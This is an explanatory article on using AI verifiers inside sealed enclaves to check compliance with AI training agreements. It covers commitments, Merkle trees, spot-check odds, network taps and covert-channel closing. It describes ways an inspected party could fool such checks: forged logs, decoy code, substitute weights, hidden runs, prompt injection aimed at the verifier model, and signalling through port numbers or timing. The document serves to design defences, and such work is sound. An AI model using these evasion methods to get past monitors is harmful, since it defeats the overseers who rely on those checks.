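# Authenticity and completeness of the code, weights and logs shown to an AI verifier

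## What an AI verifier is given and how its inputs can mislead it

An AI verifier is an AI model that reads a developer's confidential files inside a sealed computing environment and releases only a verdict on whether the developer has kept an agreement. Researchers propose such verifiers for parties that want assurance about each other's AI work but will not share their files, such as rival states that have agreed to limit training. The inspected party is the developer or state whose work is examined, and the inspecting party is the body or state that wants the assurance. Many papers call the inspected party the prover, and the same papers often call the inspecting party the verifier.

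The questions put to an AI verifier can be concrete. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, gives two examples from its work building verification tools: whether the model running on certain machines is one that has passed certain evaluations, and whether training follows agreed code and data. A human inspector could settle either question by reading the code and the logs, but would learn the developer's trade secrets in the process. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from a scientific advisory board, holds that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside checks. A model in a sealed environment could instead read everything, answer one question and then be deleted along with whatever it read.

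The verifier judges only the files that the inspected party supplies. If those files are false or incomplete, it can reason without error and still reach a conclusion that is true of the files but not of the system being inspected.

### The files behind a training run

A large AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. The training code takes a batch of examples, measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this step many times, dividing the computation among thousands of specialised chips (accelerators). At intervals it saves a copy of the weights (a checkpoint) so that the developer doesn't lose the whole run if hardware fails. It also writes logs, which record details such as the error at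 each step, the data in each batch and the machines that dropped out.

The final weights also depend on the order of the data, on settings such as the size of each adjustment, and on random seeds, the starting values from which a computer generates random-looking numbers. The training transcript consists of the code, data order, settings, seeds and checkpoints. Someone with the transcript can in principle replay part of the run by loading one checkpoint, repeating the recorded steps, and comparing the result with the next checkpoint.

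An invented case gives these terms some scale. A developer trains one model on 10,000 accelerators, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, for 100 days. The run achieves 40% utilisation, meaning that its useful arithmetic comes to 40% of what the chips could do at full speed. One hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run takes

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5×10²⁵ operations.

The developer saves a checkpoint every 2.4 hours. This divides the run into 1,000 recorded intervals of about 3.5×10²² operations each, with 1,001 sets of weights counting the starting values. An agreement limits the size of the developer's training runs and forbids some kinds of training data, and the inspecting party wants to know whether the developer has complied.

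### Hashes, signatures and nonces

Every proposal for answering that kind of question uses the same three cryptographic tools. The first is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short value, typically 32 bytes. Altering one character of the file changes the value completely, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same value. Handing over the hash therefore fixes the file's content without revealing it, and a hash used this way is called a commitment. The hypothetical developer could commit to all 1,001 sets of weights in about 32 kilobytes. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists among its example treaty rules a requirement that developers give at least one independent body commitments to every checkpoint and to the training data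 used between checkpoints.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner keeps one key private and signs a file with it; anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the private key signed exactly that file. A nonce is a number used only once. To guard against a recycled answer, an inspecting party sends a fresh random nonce and accepts only a signed reply that contains it. In *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), each participant supplies a nonce and checks that the sealed machine's signed report contains it before releasing any data.

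Hashes, signatures and nonces protect a file only after somebody hashes or signs it, so they don't verify how it was created. A fabricated log can be hashed like any other, a signature identifies who vouched for a log but doesn't make it true, and an old file can be sent with a fresh nonce.

### A verifier in a sealed box

The auditor-in-a-box, an open-source prototype from July 2026, combines the parts of a sealed verifier at small scale. It runs an openly available language model inside an enclave, a protected region of a processor whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read. Each party can confirm from outside that the enclave has loaded the program they expect by checking its attestation, a statement about the device's software signed with a hardware key.

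The two parties first write a plan that lists the inputs, processing steps and outputs. Each step is either fixed Python code or an instruction to a named open model. Both parties sign the whole plan. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* describes a protocol with the same structure, in which any change of scope needs new signatures from both parties and the enclave never evaluates a question outside the scope. After the plan is signed, the party with the private data encrypts it so that only the enclave can decrypt it. The enclave then runs the plan and releases only the agreed outputs.

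The last step can be ordinary deterministic code with no model in it. If that code can output only a yes or a no, at most one bit leaves the enclave per run, even if the model upstream has gone badly wrong. A related design applies the same logic by letting the inspecting party ask only a limited number of true-or-false questions about a private dataset.

In the prototype's example, a user uploads her own chat messages, and an AI company may ask only what share concerns work and what share is personal. The enclave checks that the question fits the agreed policy, sorts the conversations, strips out personal details, omits any group smaller than three and returns the counts. A ledger that allows additions but no deletions stores the signatures, verdicts and any appeals, without the underlying data. The prototype runs on real confidential-computing hardware, but the demonstration offers no security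 yet, because any visitor can sign in as both parties and see each side's data. No counterparty with a motive to break the system has tried to do so.

The prototype's designers consider one way inputs can mislead the model: prompt injection, in which a file contains text that steers the model reading it. Because the model is openly available, the inspected party can test attacks on its own copy until one works. The designers suggest naming several interchangeable models in the plan and drawing one at random when the plan runs, so that an attack has to work on all of them. Each side could also place its own secret filter in front of the model. The designers also concede that a capable model may lack the information it needs, a problem no filter addresses. For instance, to work out how a developer's cluster divides its computing time, the model may need context that nobody has put in the box.

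### Correct verdicts on the wrong files

*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) sets out the standard way to define security for a joint computation on private inputs. A real protocol is compared with an ideal case in which an incorruptible trusted party collects everyone's inputs, computes the agreed function and returns the results. This trusted party is the formal counterpart of a perfect verifier that no one can tamper with. The real protocol is secure if an attacker can do no more harm in it than in the ideal case. Even in the ideal case, a dishonest participant may submit "some other input of the same length" in place of its own, and the definition allows this because no protocol can prevent it.

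The developer's true records are *x*, the records it submits are *w*, and the question is *f*. The inspecting party wants *f(x)*, but the trusted party returns *f(w)*. For example, *f* might add up the operations in the training logs and compare the total with a limit of 2×10²⁵. If the developer submits only 500 of its 1,000 intervals, relabelled as a complete run, the verifier finds about 1.7×10²⁵ operations and reports compliance. Its arithmetic is right, and a better model or a stronger enclave would produce the same answer.

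Trask and colleagues illustrate enclaves with the puzzle of two millionaires who want to learn which of them is richer without disclosing their balances. An enclave can compare the two balances and then delete them, but it cannot check that either one matches a real bank account unless the bank signs the balance. Similarly, evidence about a developer's inputs has to come from a source other than the developer.

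Authenticity means that the files shown are the unaltered ones that the real work used or produced. Completeness means that they include everything relevant to the question. If a developer hands over accurate records of one training run but doesn't disclose a second relevant run, every file is authentic but the collection is incomplete. An inspector can test authenticity one file at a time, but can't establish completeness by examining the submitted files, however closely, because other relevant files may exist.

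The auditor-in-a-box proposal makes almost the same distinction, between a positive commitment, proof that a claimed activity is happening, and a negative commitment, proof that nothing else is going on. ("Commitment" here means an assurance, not a hash commitment.) A weekly automated check on whether a company's training queries touch certain personal data supplies only the positive kind, because the company could run the same queries elsewhere, out of the auditor's sight. The proposal relies partly on people to address this. An independent evaluator gets inside access, works out which questions are worth asking, turns them into automated checks, and returns periodically to confirm that the checks still connect to the real production systems. METR, an evaluation organisation, set a precedent by placing a tester inside Anthropic. The proposal claims that using such an evaluator yields both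 kinds of assurance, because the evaluator has had access to the whole system. But it also says the evaluator sees only part of the codebase, and the negative assurance can cover only the parts the evaluator has access to.

Machine records can also be authentic but incomplete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers certificates in which hardware attests that a model came from specific code and data, and calls for them to be comprehensive as well as authentic. Restricting which software a machine can start could prevent the inspected party from deleting certificates or declining to make them. But an undeclared computing cluster would still produce no certificates. The verifier therefore needs a complete list of machines as well as complete records from each known machine.

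### Kinds of false input

False inputs fall into a few broad types. The table lists each type, the fact it conceals, and evidence that could reveal that fact.

| False input | True fact it hides | Check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctored logs, with entries that someone altered or wrote after the event | What the machines computed, when, and on which data | Comparison with hashes from a network tap, a device that copies or hashes traffic on a cable; replay of randomly chosen intervals |
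| A decoy repository of plausible code that did not do the work | Which program produced or runs the model | Attestation of the software that the machines loaded; a fresh build of the code to see whether it matches |
| Substitute weights | Which model the developer trained, or which one it serves | Comparison with an earlier commitment; comparison of outputs with those of the live service |
| Omitted runs | How much work took place in total, and where | An account of every declared machine's time; external observables such as power use and chip purchases |

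Omission is a failure of completeness, and the other rows describe failures of authenticity. A serious deception would probably need several of these at once. Substitute weights look odd without a training history that leads to them, and a decoy repository needs logs that its code could have produced. This helps the inspecting party, because a forger has to keep the code, logs and weights consistent.

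A false log entry for interval 400 of the invented run might name permitted data where the developer used forbidden data. If replay were exact, replaying that interval with the permitted data would produce a different checkpoint from the saved one. The developer could replace the saved checkpoint with the one the false entry implies, but replaying interval 401 from it would then not reach the next saved checkpoint. To make the whole chain consistent, the developer would have to retrain the remaining 600 intervals, using 60% of the original run's compute, and would end up with a different model from the one it wanted to protect. Replay would not reveal an omitted second run on separate machines, because the 1,000 recorded intervals would still be consistent with each other. The last row of the table therefore depends on evidence from outside the files.

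Some false inputs are accidental. Developers lose logs in crashes or export the wrong version of a repository, and the resulting mismatch can look just like a forgery.

### The covert adversary

How good the checks must be depends on what one assumes about the cheater. Before Aumann and Lindell, cryptographers mostly worked with two types of dishonest participant. The semi-honest type follows every instruction but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it sees, which is too mild an assumption for a rival state. The malicious type may do anything, and protocols that withstand it tend to be inefficient. Aumann and Lindell added a type in between, the covert adversary, which will cheat in any way it can but does not want to be caught. They had in mind business, politics and diplomacy, where being caught damages a party's reputation.

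Under their definition, a protocol has deterrence factor ε if an adversary whose strategy succeeds in cheating with probability *p* faces detection with probability at least ε × *p*. The requirement scales with *p* because a flat requirement of, say, 50% would be impossible to meet. An adversary that behaves honestly 99 times in 100 can expect detection at most one time in 100.

In the paper's two-party protocol, one side prepares several encrypted copies of the computation, and the other side opens all but one to check them and uses the last. A second safeguard splits each input bit into random shares. Raising ε requires more copies and more shares. Three of each give ε = 1/2, and ten of each give about 9/10. Spot checks on a training run work in a similar way, with the inspected party fixing its records before learning which of them it must open.

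Cankaya applies the idea to treaties between states and says that deterrence requires the probability of detection times the penalty to exceed the expected gain. Suppose the invented developer falsifies a single interval. After it has committed to all 1,000, the inspecting party challenges 100 of them, which means that it demands the data behind those commitments. It picks the 100 at random so that the developer cannot predict them. If checking the false interval is certain to expose it, the chance of detection is 10%, and the penalty must be more than ten times the gain. If detection also wipes out the gain, a penalty of more than nine times the gain is enough. In the strictest of Aumann and Lindell's three definitions, an adversary that is caught learns nothing from the attempt. That will be hard to match in AI agreements, since a developer whose forbidden training run is discovered may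 still have the weights.

Cankaya argues that assuming a covert adversary makes the defender's task much easier. Unlike an openly hostile party, which can attack as often as it likes, a covert one fails if it is caught once, so several imperfect checks can together form a strong deterrent. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) makes the same assumption for agreements between rival nations.

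The first of three difficulties with it comes from Aumann and Lindell's definitions, which count as cheating only what would be impossible with a trusted party. A party can give a false input even to a trusted party, so their detection probability ε does not cover doctored logs or missing runs. The probability of detecting those stays at zero until some other mechanism, such as an early commitment or a network tap, lets an inspecting party observe that the input is false.

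A cheat who can pass off a discrepancy as a malfunction faces a smaller expected penalty, even when the verifier detects the discrepancy. Cankaya notes that a failed hash check does not show whether the cause was evasion, a stray bit flip or faulty evaluation software. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* makes a similar point about the small rounding differences between repeated AI computations. A cheat can also practise in private on a replica of the verification equipment and make a real attempt only when the method is reliable, although Cankaya expects layered checks to make that difficult.

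Finally, the gain from cheating may outweigh the risk of exposure. Aumann and Lindell say that one cannot expect parties to avoid exposure no matter what they would have to give up. A state that believed one hidden training run would bring it a decisive advantage might accept a high chance of discovery, particularly if it came after the run had finished. The inequality then holds only if the penalty is severe enough to match that advantage or detection comes early enough to stop the run.

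### Prototypes and agreements so far

The nearest thing to a sealed verifier in real use is the pilot that Trask and colleagues describe. Google placed a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave on an Nvidia H100 accelerator. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it there with confidential prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own private prompt set. Google did not see the prompts, and the testers did not see the weights. In AVERI's test, its staff judged the answers, so no AI model acted as verifier.

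The paper acknowledges that some of Google's code was proprietary, that not all of it could be inspected, and that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI knew about the limits on inspecting the code and went ahead. The more basic limit here is that attestation identifies the software around the weights. It doesn't establish whether the weights in the enclave were the ones Google serves to its customers, and neither does a benchmark score.

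Cost has become less of an obstacle. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), an earlier prototype on Amazon's enclaves, benchmarks cost 2.2 times as much to run as on ordinary processors and 21.7 times as much as on accelerators. Trask and colleagues put the overhead on the H100 below 5%, citing figures from Nvidia, and say that legal agreements and code review now take up most of the effort.

That pilot took place between organisations that had chosen to cooperate. For parties that do not trust each other, the literature offers designs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says the attestation of AI workloads still needs research before governments could rely on it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods says only that AI-enabled methods could, given the right capabilities, classify workloads or run evaluations without leaking sensitive data. *US-China Verification of Frontier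 AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other authors, also concludes that workable arrangements will take further research and testing.

No international agreement is known to use an AI verifier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limiting the number of operations used in training and checking compliance by tracking chips. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments' statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) mention neither inspection nor verification. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries' presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed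 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how that understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

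## Fix the records before the questions are known

A developer that learns the inspector's questions before handing over its records can edit the records to suit them. It can't do this if it commits to the records during the work, before anyone has chosen what to examine.

In the hypothetical run of 1,000 intervals, the training software hashes each data batch, log entry and checkpoint as it saves it. Every 2.4 hours it combines the new hashes into a single value, the root, and immediately sends the root to the inspecting party. The inspecting party stores the root with its time of arrival, and the developer keeps the files. Months later, the inspecting party picks some intervals at random. The developer must then load the files for those intervals into the sealed environment, where a simple program hashes them again and compares the result with the roots. A missing or mismatched file fails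 the challenge, and the AI verifier reads only files that pass.

The developer has to share the root promptly, because a developer can edit a file and recalculate a hash that nobody else holds. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which applies the method to a training dataset, suggests publishing the root in a public log that accepts additions but no changes.

A bare hash can also leak information. If a log entry could only be "yes" or "no", the inspecting party could hash both words and see which one matched. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) prevent this in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* by adding a secret random number to the file before hashing it. They also fix the order of the fields and round the weights to eight decimal places, so that trivial formatting differences don't change the hash.

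### A Merkle tree with four leaves

A Merkle tree is the usual way to combine many hashes into one, called the root. It joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one value remains. For example, suppose a toy hash function joins a left value L and a right value R by calculating 7L + 3R and keeping the last two digits. Four records have the hashes 17, 42, 58 and 91, which are the leaves of the tree.

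- 17 and 42 give 7×17 + 3×42 = 245, so 45.
- 58 and 91 give 7×58 + 3×91 = 679, so 79.
- 45 and 79 give 7×45 + 3×79 = 552, so the root is 52.

The inspecting party holds only the 52. When it challenges the third record, the developer reveals that record and two other values, 91 and 45. The checking program hashes the record to get 58, joins 58 with 91 to get 79, and joins 45 with 79 to get 52, which matches. The other three records stay private. If the developer had edited the third record so that its hash became 59, the program would have got 73 instead of 52. With two-digit values, a forger could quickly find a different record that also hashes to 58, but real 32-byte hashes rule this out in practice.

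Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of records it can hold, so each challenge needs only ten extra hashes (320 bytes) for a tree over 1,000 intervals and twenty for a tree over a million records. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for checking outsourced training, includes each record's position in its leaf. This stops a developer from presenting the record of one interval as the record of another.

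A simpler alternative is a hash chain, in which each new entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Changing an old entry then changes every later hash. Merkle trees can also give a growing log this protection. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft internet standard for public logs of website certificates, uses them to prove that a log still contains everything in an earlier version of it. Anyone holding a signed receipt for an entry can demand proof that the entry is in the log, and failure to supply it is evidence that the log isn't operating correctly.

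### Hashed training transcripts

Spot checks on committed data predate their use in AI. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) described how customers could test whether a storage company still had their files by sampling random blocks, without downloading everything. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed hashed training transcripts as evidence that a company or state had kept to rules on large training runs. It adapted Proof-of-Learning, a 2021 method for proving ownership of a model by showing how it was trained.

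In Shavit's design, the developer first reports only hashes of its settings, its data in order and its checkpoints. The inspector uses these hashes and some basic figures, such as the distance between neighbouring checkpoints, to choose which stretches of the run to examine. The developer then loads the actual files into a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster checks the files against the hashes, replays the chosen stretches and reports a pass or a fail. If the files pass, the same cluster can run programs that test whether the training broke a rule.

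Shavit offered a design but no experiments. He also left open how to prove that a transcript is the original, since a state might be willing to spend more on forging a false transcript of a training run than the run itself cost.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) recently tested *SciCheck*, a framework for scientists to verify each other's training runs, on small models. The scientist posts a full plan of the run to a shared ledger before starting. After every epoch (one pass through the training data), the scientist is to post a Merkle root covering that epoch's checkpoints. A second scientist then replays randomly chosen segments of 50 training steps each.

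The researchers fabricated runs by training for only part of the declared time and filling the rest of the log with slightly altered copies of genuine entries. Three statistical detectors rated a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An AI verifier that only read such logs would have the same evidence as these detectors.

Replaying ten segments per run worked much better. No run passed when half of it was fake, but 2–4% of runs passed when 30% was fake, and 31–49% passed when 10% was fake. In the worst case, nearly all the passes that the researchers traced happened because none of the ten replayed segments was fake. The networks had at most 500,000 parameters (weights), and the researchers did not implement the ledger commitments or test forgers who design their records to survive replay.

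### How many records to challenge

The pass rates follow from a short calculation. If a share *p* of the records is false, a random challenge lands on a true record with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* independent challenges all land on true records is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For *p* = 1%, 300 challenges give 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. For *p* = 0.1%, reaching 95% takes 3,000 challenges. The number needed is roughly 3/*p*, however many records there are. For runs that are 10% fake, Nguyen and colleagues calculate that 29 segments are enough.

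An inspecting party would sample without replacement, since it would not challenge the same interval twice, and this slightly improves its odds. If *F* of *N* records are false and the party checks *n*, the chance of missing all the false ones is the number of ways to choose *n* records from the *N* − *F* true ones, divided by the number of ways to choose *n* from all *N*. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of finding at least one false record, shown below for the invented run of 1,000 intervals.

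| False intervals | 30 challenges | 100 challenges | 300 challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| 10 | 26% | 65% | 97% |
| 100 | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Spot checks are therefore much better at catching widespread falsification than a single false record. To find one false interval with 95% probability, the inspecting party would have to challenge 950 of the 1,000. One interval is only 0.1% of the run's computation, so missing it hardly matters for a limit on total training, but one interval could be enough to train on a small forbidden dataset. If the inspecting party has reason to worry about particular intervals, it can check all of those and sample the rest at random.

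The calculation assumes that a check always catches a false record and never flags a true one. Su and colleagues use the same formula to work out how often an audit would reject an honest developer. If rounding differences made one honest interval in the 1,000 fail its check, an audit with 300 challenges would raise a false alarm 30% of the time.

### Record size, timing, storage and randomness

The same amount of replay is more likely to find a false record if each record covers less of the run. Suppose that one whole interval of the invented run is false and the inspecting party can replay 30% of the run. With 1,000 intervals, it has a 30% chance of finding the false one. If the developer had committed to 10,000 intervals, each a tenth as long, the same falsehood would fill ten of them, and replaying 3,000 would give a 97% chance of finding at least one.

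Shorter intervals take more storage, because each interval needs its own checkpoint. For a modelled run of a million steps that adjusted about 25 million parameters, Su and colleagues calculated that keeping a checkpoint after every step would take 90.60 TiB (tebibytes, about 1.1 trillion bytes each). Keeping one every 2,000 steps would take 46.48 GiB, about 2,000 times less.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a way to make a record for every training step with much less storage. The software multiplies each block of weights by a fixed, smaller matrix and hashes the result, which is much quicker than hashing all the weights. It replays about 1% of steps during training and then frees the memory. On a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer. But the software runs on the trainer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot tamper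 with the part that does the signing, which rival states are unlikely to accept.

The schemes also differ in when the developer commits and in who chooses the challenges.

| Scheme | What the developer commits to | When | What selects the challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Settings, data order and checkpoints | Periodically, with settings and data before training if possible | The inspecting party |
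| Su and colleagues | Training state at regular steps | After training ends | A public random value that appears after the commitment |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Segments of 50 steps | After each epoch | The ledger's next block, in the design; a draw made in advance, in the tests |
| Liu and Sharma | Every step | As each step finishes | Protected software on the trainer's machine |

A developer that commits to its records only after training ends can revise them at any time during the run. It has the least room to do so if it commits to the data before training, but Shavit notes that this is hard to extend to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at a task, so much of the data doesn't exist in advance. The developer can still commit to each batch of attempts as soon as the model produces it.

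How long the developer must keep its files depends partly on how much storage they need. Shavit says that one checkpoint may take terabytes. At two terabytes each, the 1,001 checkpoints of the invented run would fill about two petabytes. In the design by Nguyen and colleagues, the scientist deletes every segment not picked in that epoch's draw, which cuts peak storage by a factor of 5 to 17 but means that nobody can challenge those segments later. Cankaya prefers to keep old records open to challenge, because inspectors can recheck them with better software, and a cheat then has to guess what future software will detect. His draft also lets the developer discard data that it can reproduce exactly on demand. As a compromise, the developer could keep the data, settings, logs and some of the checkpoints for years, and regenerate the other checkpoints by replay.

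The developer must not be able to predict the challenges before its commitment is final. Su and colleagues calculate them from the committed roots and a public random value that appears only afterwards, such as the hash of a later blockchain block. If the challenges depended on the roots alone, the developer could keep making harmless changes to its records until the challenges missed the false ones. With ten false intervals and 300 challenges, that would take about 36 attempts on average.

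Two governments that distrust every public source of randomness could generate the random value together. Each commits to a secret number, both then reveal their numbers, and the sum determines the challenges. Neither side can bias the result as long as the rules count a refusal to reveal as a failure.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a fixed number of challenges is drawn epoch by epoch, a scientist who has seen the last one knows that nobody will examine the rest of the run. They suggest selecting each segment independently with the same small probability, so that earlier draws reveal nothing about later ones.

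### False and missing records

If a developer writes a false log entry and hashes it immediately, the entry will pass the hash check at every later challenge. Xu and colleagues say their hash-chained training ledger establishes the integrity of the records but doesn't prove that the computation was correct. The percentages above therefore apply only if a further check, such as replay or a comparison with independently captured traffic, can distinguish false records from true ones.

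No one can challenge a record that the developer never committed. The inspecting party expects a numbered root every 2.4 hours during a declared run, so it can easily see a gap, but an undeclared second run leaves no gap and can never appear in the sample.

A developer could also commit to genuine records of one run and hand over the model from another. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their protocol, which doesn't require the segments to form one continuous run. Su and colleagues prevent this by requiring neighbouring intervals to share a checkpoint and checking that the first checkpoint matches the declared starting model and the last matches the delivered model.

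Early commitment makes a false history harder to invent because the developer has to prepare it for any question the verifier might later ask. A developer that expects a question about biological data, for example, can just clean up the entries that mention biology. Shavit adds that inspectors can keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

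The forger also has too little time. For the false history to survive replay, the developer has to retrain the 600 intervals that follow a forbidden interval 400, which takes 60 days on the same machines. If it had to submit nothing until the end, it could do this after the real run had finished. With a root due every 2.4 hours, it has to produce the clean history on schedule while the forbidden run continues on other machines. From interval 400 onwards, it needs a second cluster of 10,000 accelerators, hidden from the inspecting party.

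## Record activity at points the inspected party cannot edit

A network tap can expose a log entry that was false from the start, which early commitment can't do. The tap hashes the traffic on a cable directly, so the hash depends on what crossed the cable rather than on what the developer's software wrote down.

Suppose a cluster answers a customer's request with forbidden material and the developer logs a harmless answer instead. The tap has already hashed the real answer. If the inspecting party challenges that hash, the developer can either produce the real answer, which reveals the breach, or fail the challenge by producing nothing or the harmless answer, which doesn't match the hash. To avoid detection, the developer would have had to send harmless traffic through the tap at the time and get the forbidden answer out by another route. Much of the engineering in tap designs goes into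 closing those other routes.

### The path of one request

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public design. Its Secure Gateway Device sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world.

A customer's request reaches the data centre encrypted. The developer's gateway decrypts it and passes it to the device, which hashes the content, rewrites some of the delivery information and forwards the request to the accelerators. The model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The answer leaves through the same device, which hashes it too.

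The hashes travel to the inspecting party on a separate optical fibre. A passive splitter on the fibre sends a copy of the light to the developer, which recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic. If the two sets match, the developer knows that the messages contain only hashes. Each side records when the hashes arrive. The device adds no timestamps, because somebody could hide information in their last digits.

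The simplest splitter is two strands of glass fused together, with no transistors or software. Rival states could both inspect one, but they have no comparable way to inspect a chip. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* points out that researchers have sabotaged chips by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding any circuitry for an inspector to find. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, with little success. The gateway design avoids this problem by letting each side use processors that only it trusts and giving the other side a copy of what those processors send.

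The inspecting party's hash processor could still signal through tiny changes in the timing or brightness of the light. The hashes therefore pass through a second device, controlled by the developer, which resends them on its own schedule. Another splitter lets the inspecting party confirm that this device hasn't changed them.

The main device rewrites delivery information for a similar reason. A computer that opens a connection can choose a port number, so an accomplice could send one bit per connection by using port 5000 for a zero and 5001 for a one. At 1,000 connections per second, that is about 10 megabytes a day. The device replaces such numbers with random ones that the two sides generate together, as they could for choosing challenges. It also holds packets briefly, perhaps for 10 milliseconds, and releases them on a fixed schedule in a fixed order, so that neither the gaps nor the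 order can carry a message.

### The plaintext that the developer keeps

The inspecting party holds only hashes, so the developer has to keep all the data that was hashed. The developer also needs an index of which answers each hash covers, because the device hashes packets in fixed groups that can start or end partway through an answer. For example, if each group has 150 packets of one token each, and one answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. If the inspecting party challenges that hash, the developer has to find both answers.

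Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for a site with 100,000 accelerators producing 200 million tokens per second. Chat services often wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting, which brings a year's output to 1,260 petabytes. Hard drives for that much data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the site. This estimate is an upper bound because the developer could compress the data or regenerate the formatting. If the device hashed every packet separately, the inspecting party would have to store another 200 petabytes of hashes. One hash for every 150 packets would reduce that to about 1.3 petabytes.

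Hashing packets in larger groups also protects the developer's secrets. If each hash covered one token in a predictable format, the inspecting party could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary and look up every token the model wrote. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could recover meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens in a month. A group of 100 packets makes guessing infeasible, but the developer then has to supply and explain more data for each challenge.

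Storing a year of conversations also puts customers' privacy at risk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises this concern about user data in particular and says there are several ways to reduce it.

### Chain of custody to the sealed environment

A chain of custody records who held an item, and how it was protected, from capture to examination. Police normally keep evidence away from the suspect, but here the developer under inspection stores it. The inspecting party can still detect changes because it already has the hashes. The developer could try to stop the hashes from reaching the inspecting party, so Cankaya's draft architecture for MIRI suggests that taps also sign a running Merkle root, which would expose any gap.

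After a challenge, according to the draft, the inspecting party sends the hashes it has chosen into a sealed environment through a data diode, which is a one-way link. The environment is inside the developer's own data centre, so confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. The developer loads the matching plaintext, the settings needed for replay, and a manifest listing which hashes belong to which files or conversations. The environment checks the manifest against the data, so nobody has to take it on trust.

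The environment contains at least three small clusters, built from different hardware and software. The developer, the inspecting party and a third party each trust a different one. Splitters feed every cluster the same input. Each cluster hashes the plaintext again, compares the result with the challenged hashes, reassembles the packets into files and conversations, and replays the computation. After these checks, an AI verifier reads the material and judges whether it complies with the agreement. The clusters compare their verdicts, and a verdict leaves the environment only if they agree.

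The procedure can stop early in three ways, which call for different responses.

- If plaintext is missing or doesn't match its hash, the developer has failed the challenge outright.
- If replay gives a different output from the recorded one, the developer may have misdescribed the work, or the equipment may be faulty. Both possibilities need investigation.
- If the clusters disagree, no verdict comes out, and the disagreement itself needs investigation.

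A sabotaged cluster could disagree on purpose, and each deliberate fault would leak one bit to the inspecting party. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate. Honest clusters might also disagree because of rounding differences, so he would require them to reproduce the original arithmetic exactly. He would also keep the released verdict very short.

Replaying a large model takes fast accelerators, which are too complex for either side to vouch for. The draft pairs them with a small, simple computer that each side can secure for itself. This computer gives the accelerators the inputs but withholds the output that the developer claims, so a compromised accelerator can't just copy it. The computer then compares the claimed output with the replayed one.

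Arms control offers a partial precedent for the sealed environment. Two systems, CIVET and TRIS, analyse radiation measurements from nuclear warheads behind a barrier. CIVET gives inspectors only a go or no-go result. Both do a much simpler job than reading a developer's files.

### Seals, cameras, guards and inspections

Hashes can't stop somebody from running a second cable around the tap, so the design also needs physical protection. In Cankaya's draft, cameras and guards continuously monitor who enters the data centre, which equipment they touch, the tap cabling and the outer boundary. Guards can take bribes or orders, so the developer may insist on inspection teams whose members come from different backgrounds and watch each other. Sensors monitor for unusual radio signals and sound, and send the inspecting party only an alarm.

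Tamper-evident seals show that someone has opened a housing, as long as an inspector later examines the seal and nobody has copied it. Cankaya treats them as an extra layer of defence and doubts that any seal will soon give full assurance against a capable state if nobody guards the hardware.

Cameras and seals also don't protect against a device that was compromised before it arrived. Inspectors can reduce some of this risk by picking parts at random and confirming who made them and whether they work as specified. The splitters and diodes should be easy to replace, so that a laboratory can take one apart at short notice. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, adds that both sides should keep the taps under surveillance during transport, in case someone mixes a counterfeit in with the genuine ones. Inspectors don't have to certify the chips, because each side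 relies only on its own. The draft leaves open how to install the taps securely and how to power them.

### What a tap misses

A tap fixes which bytes crossed a boundary and roughly when. It doesn't show which model produced them.

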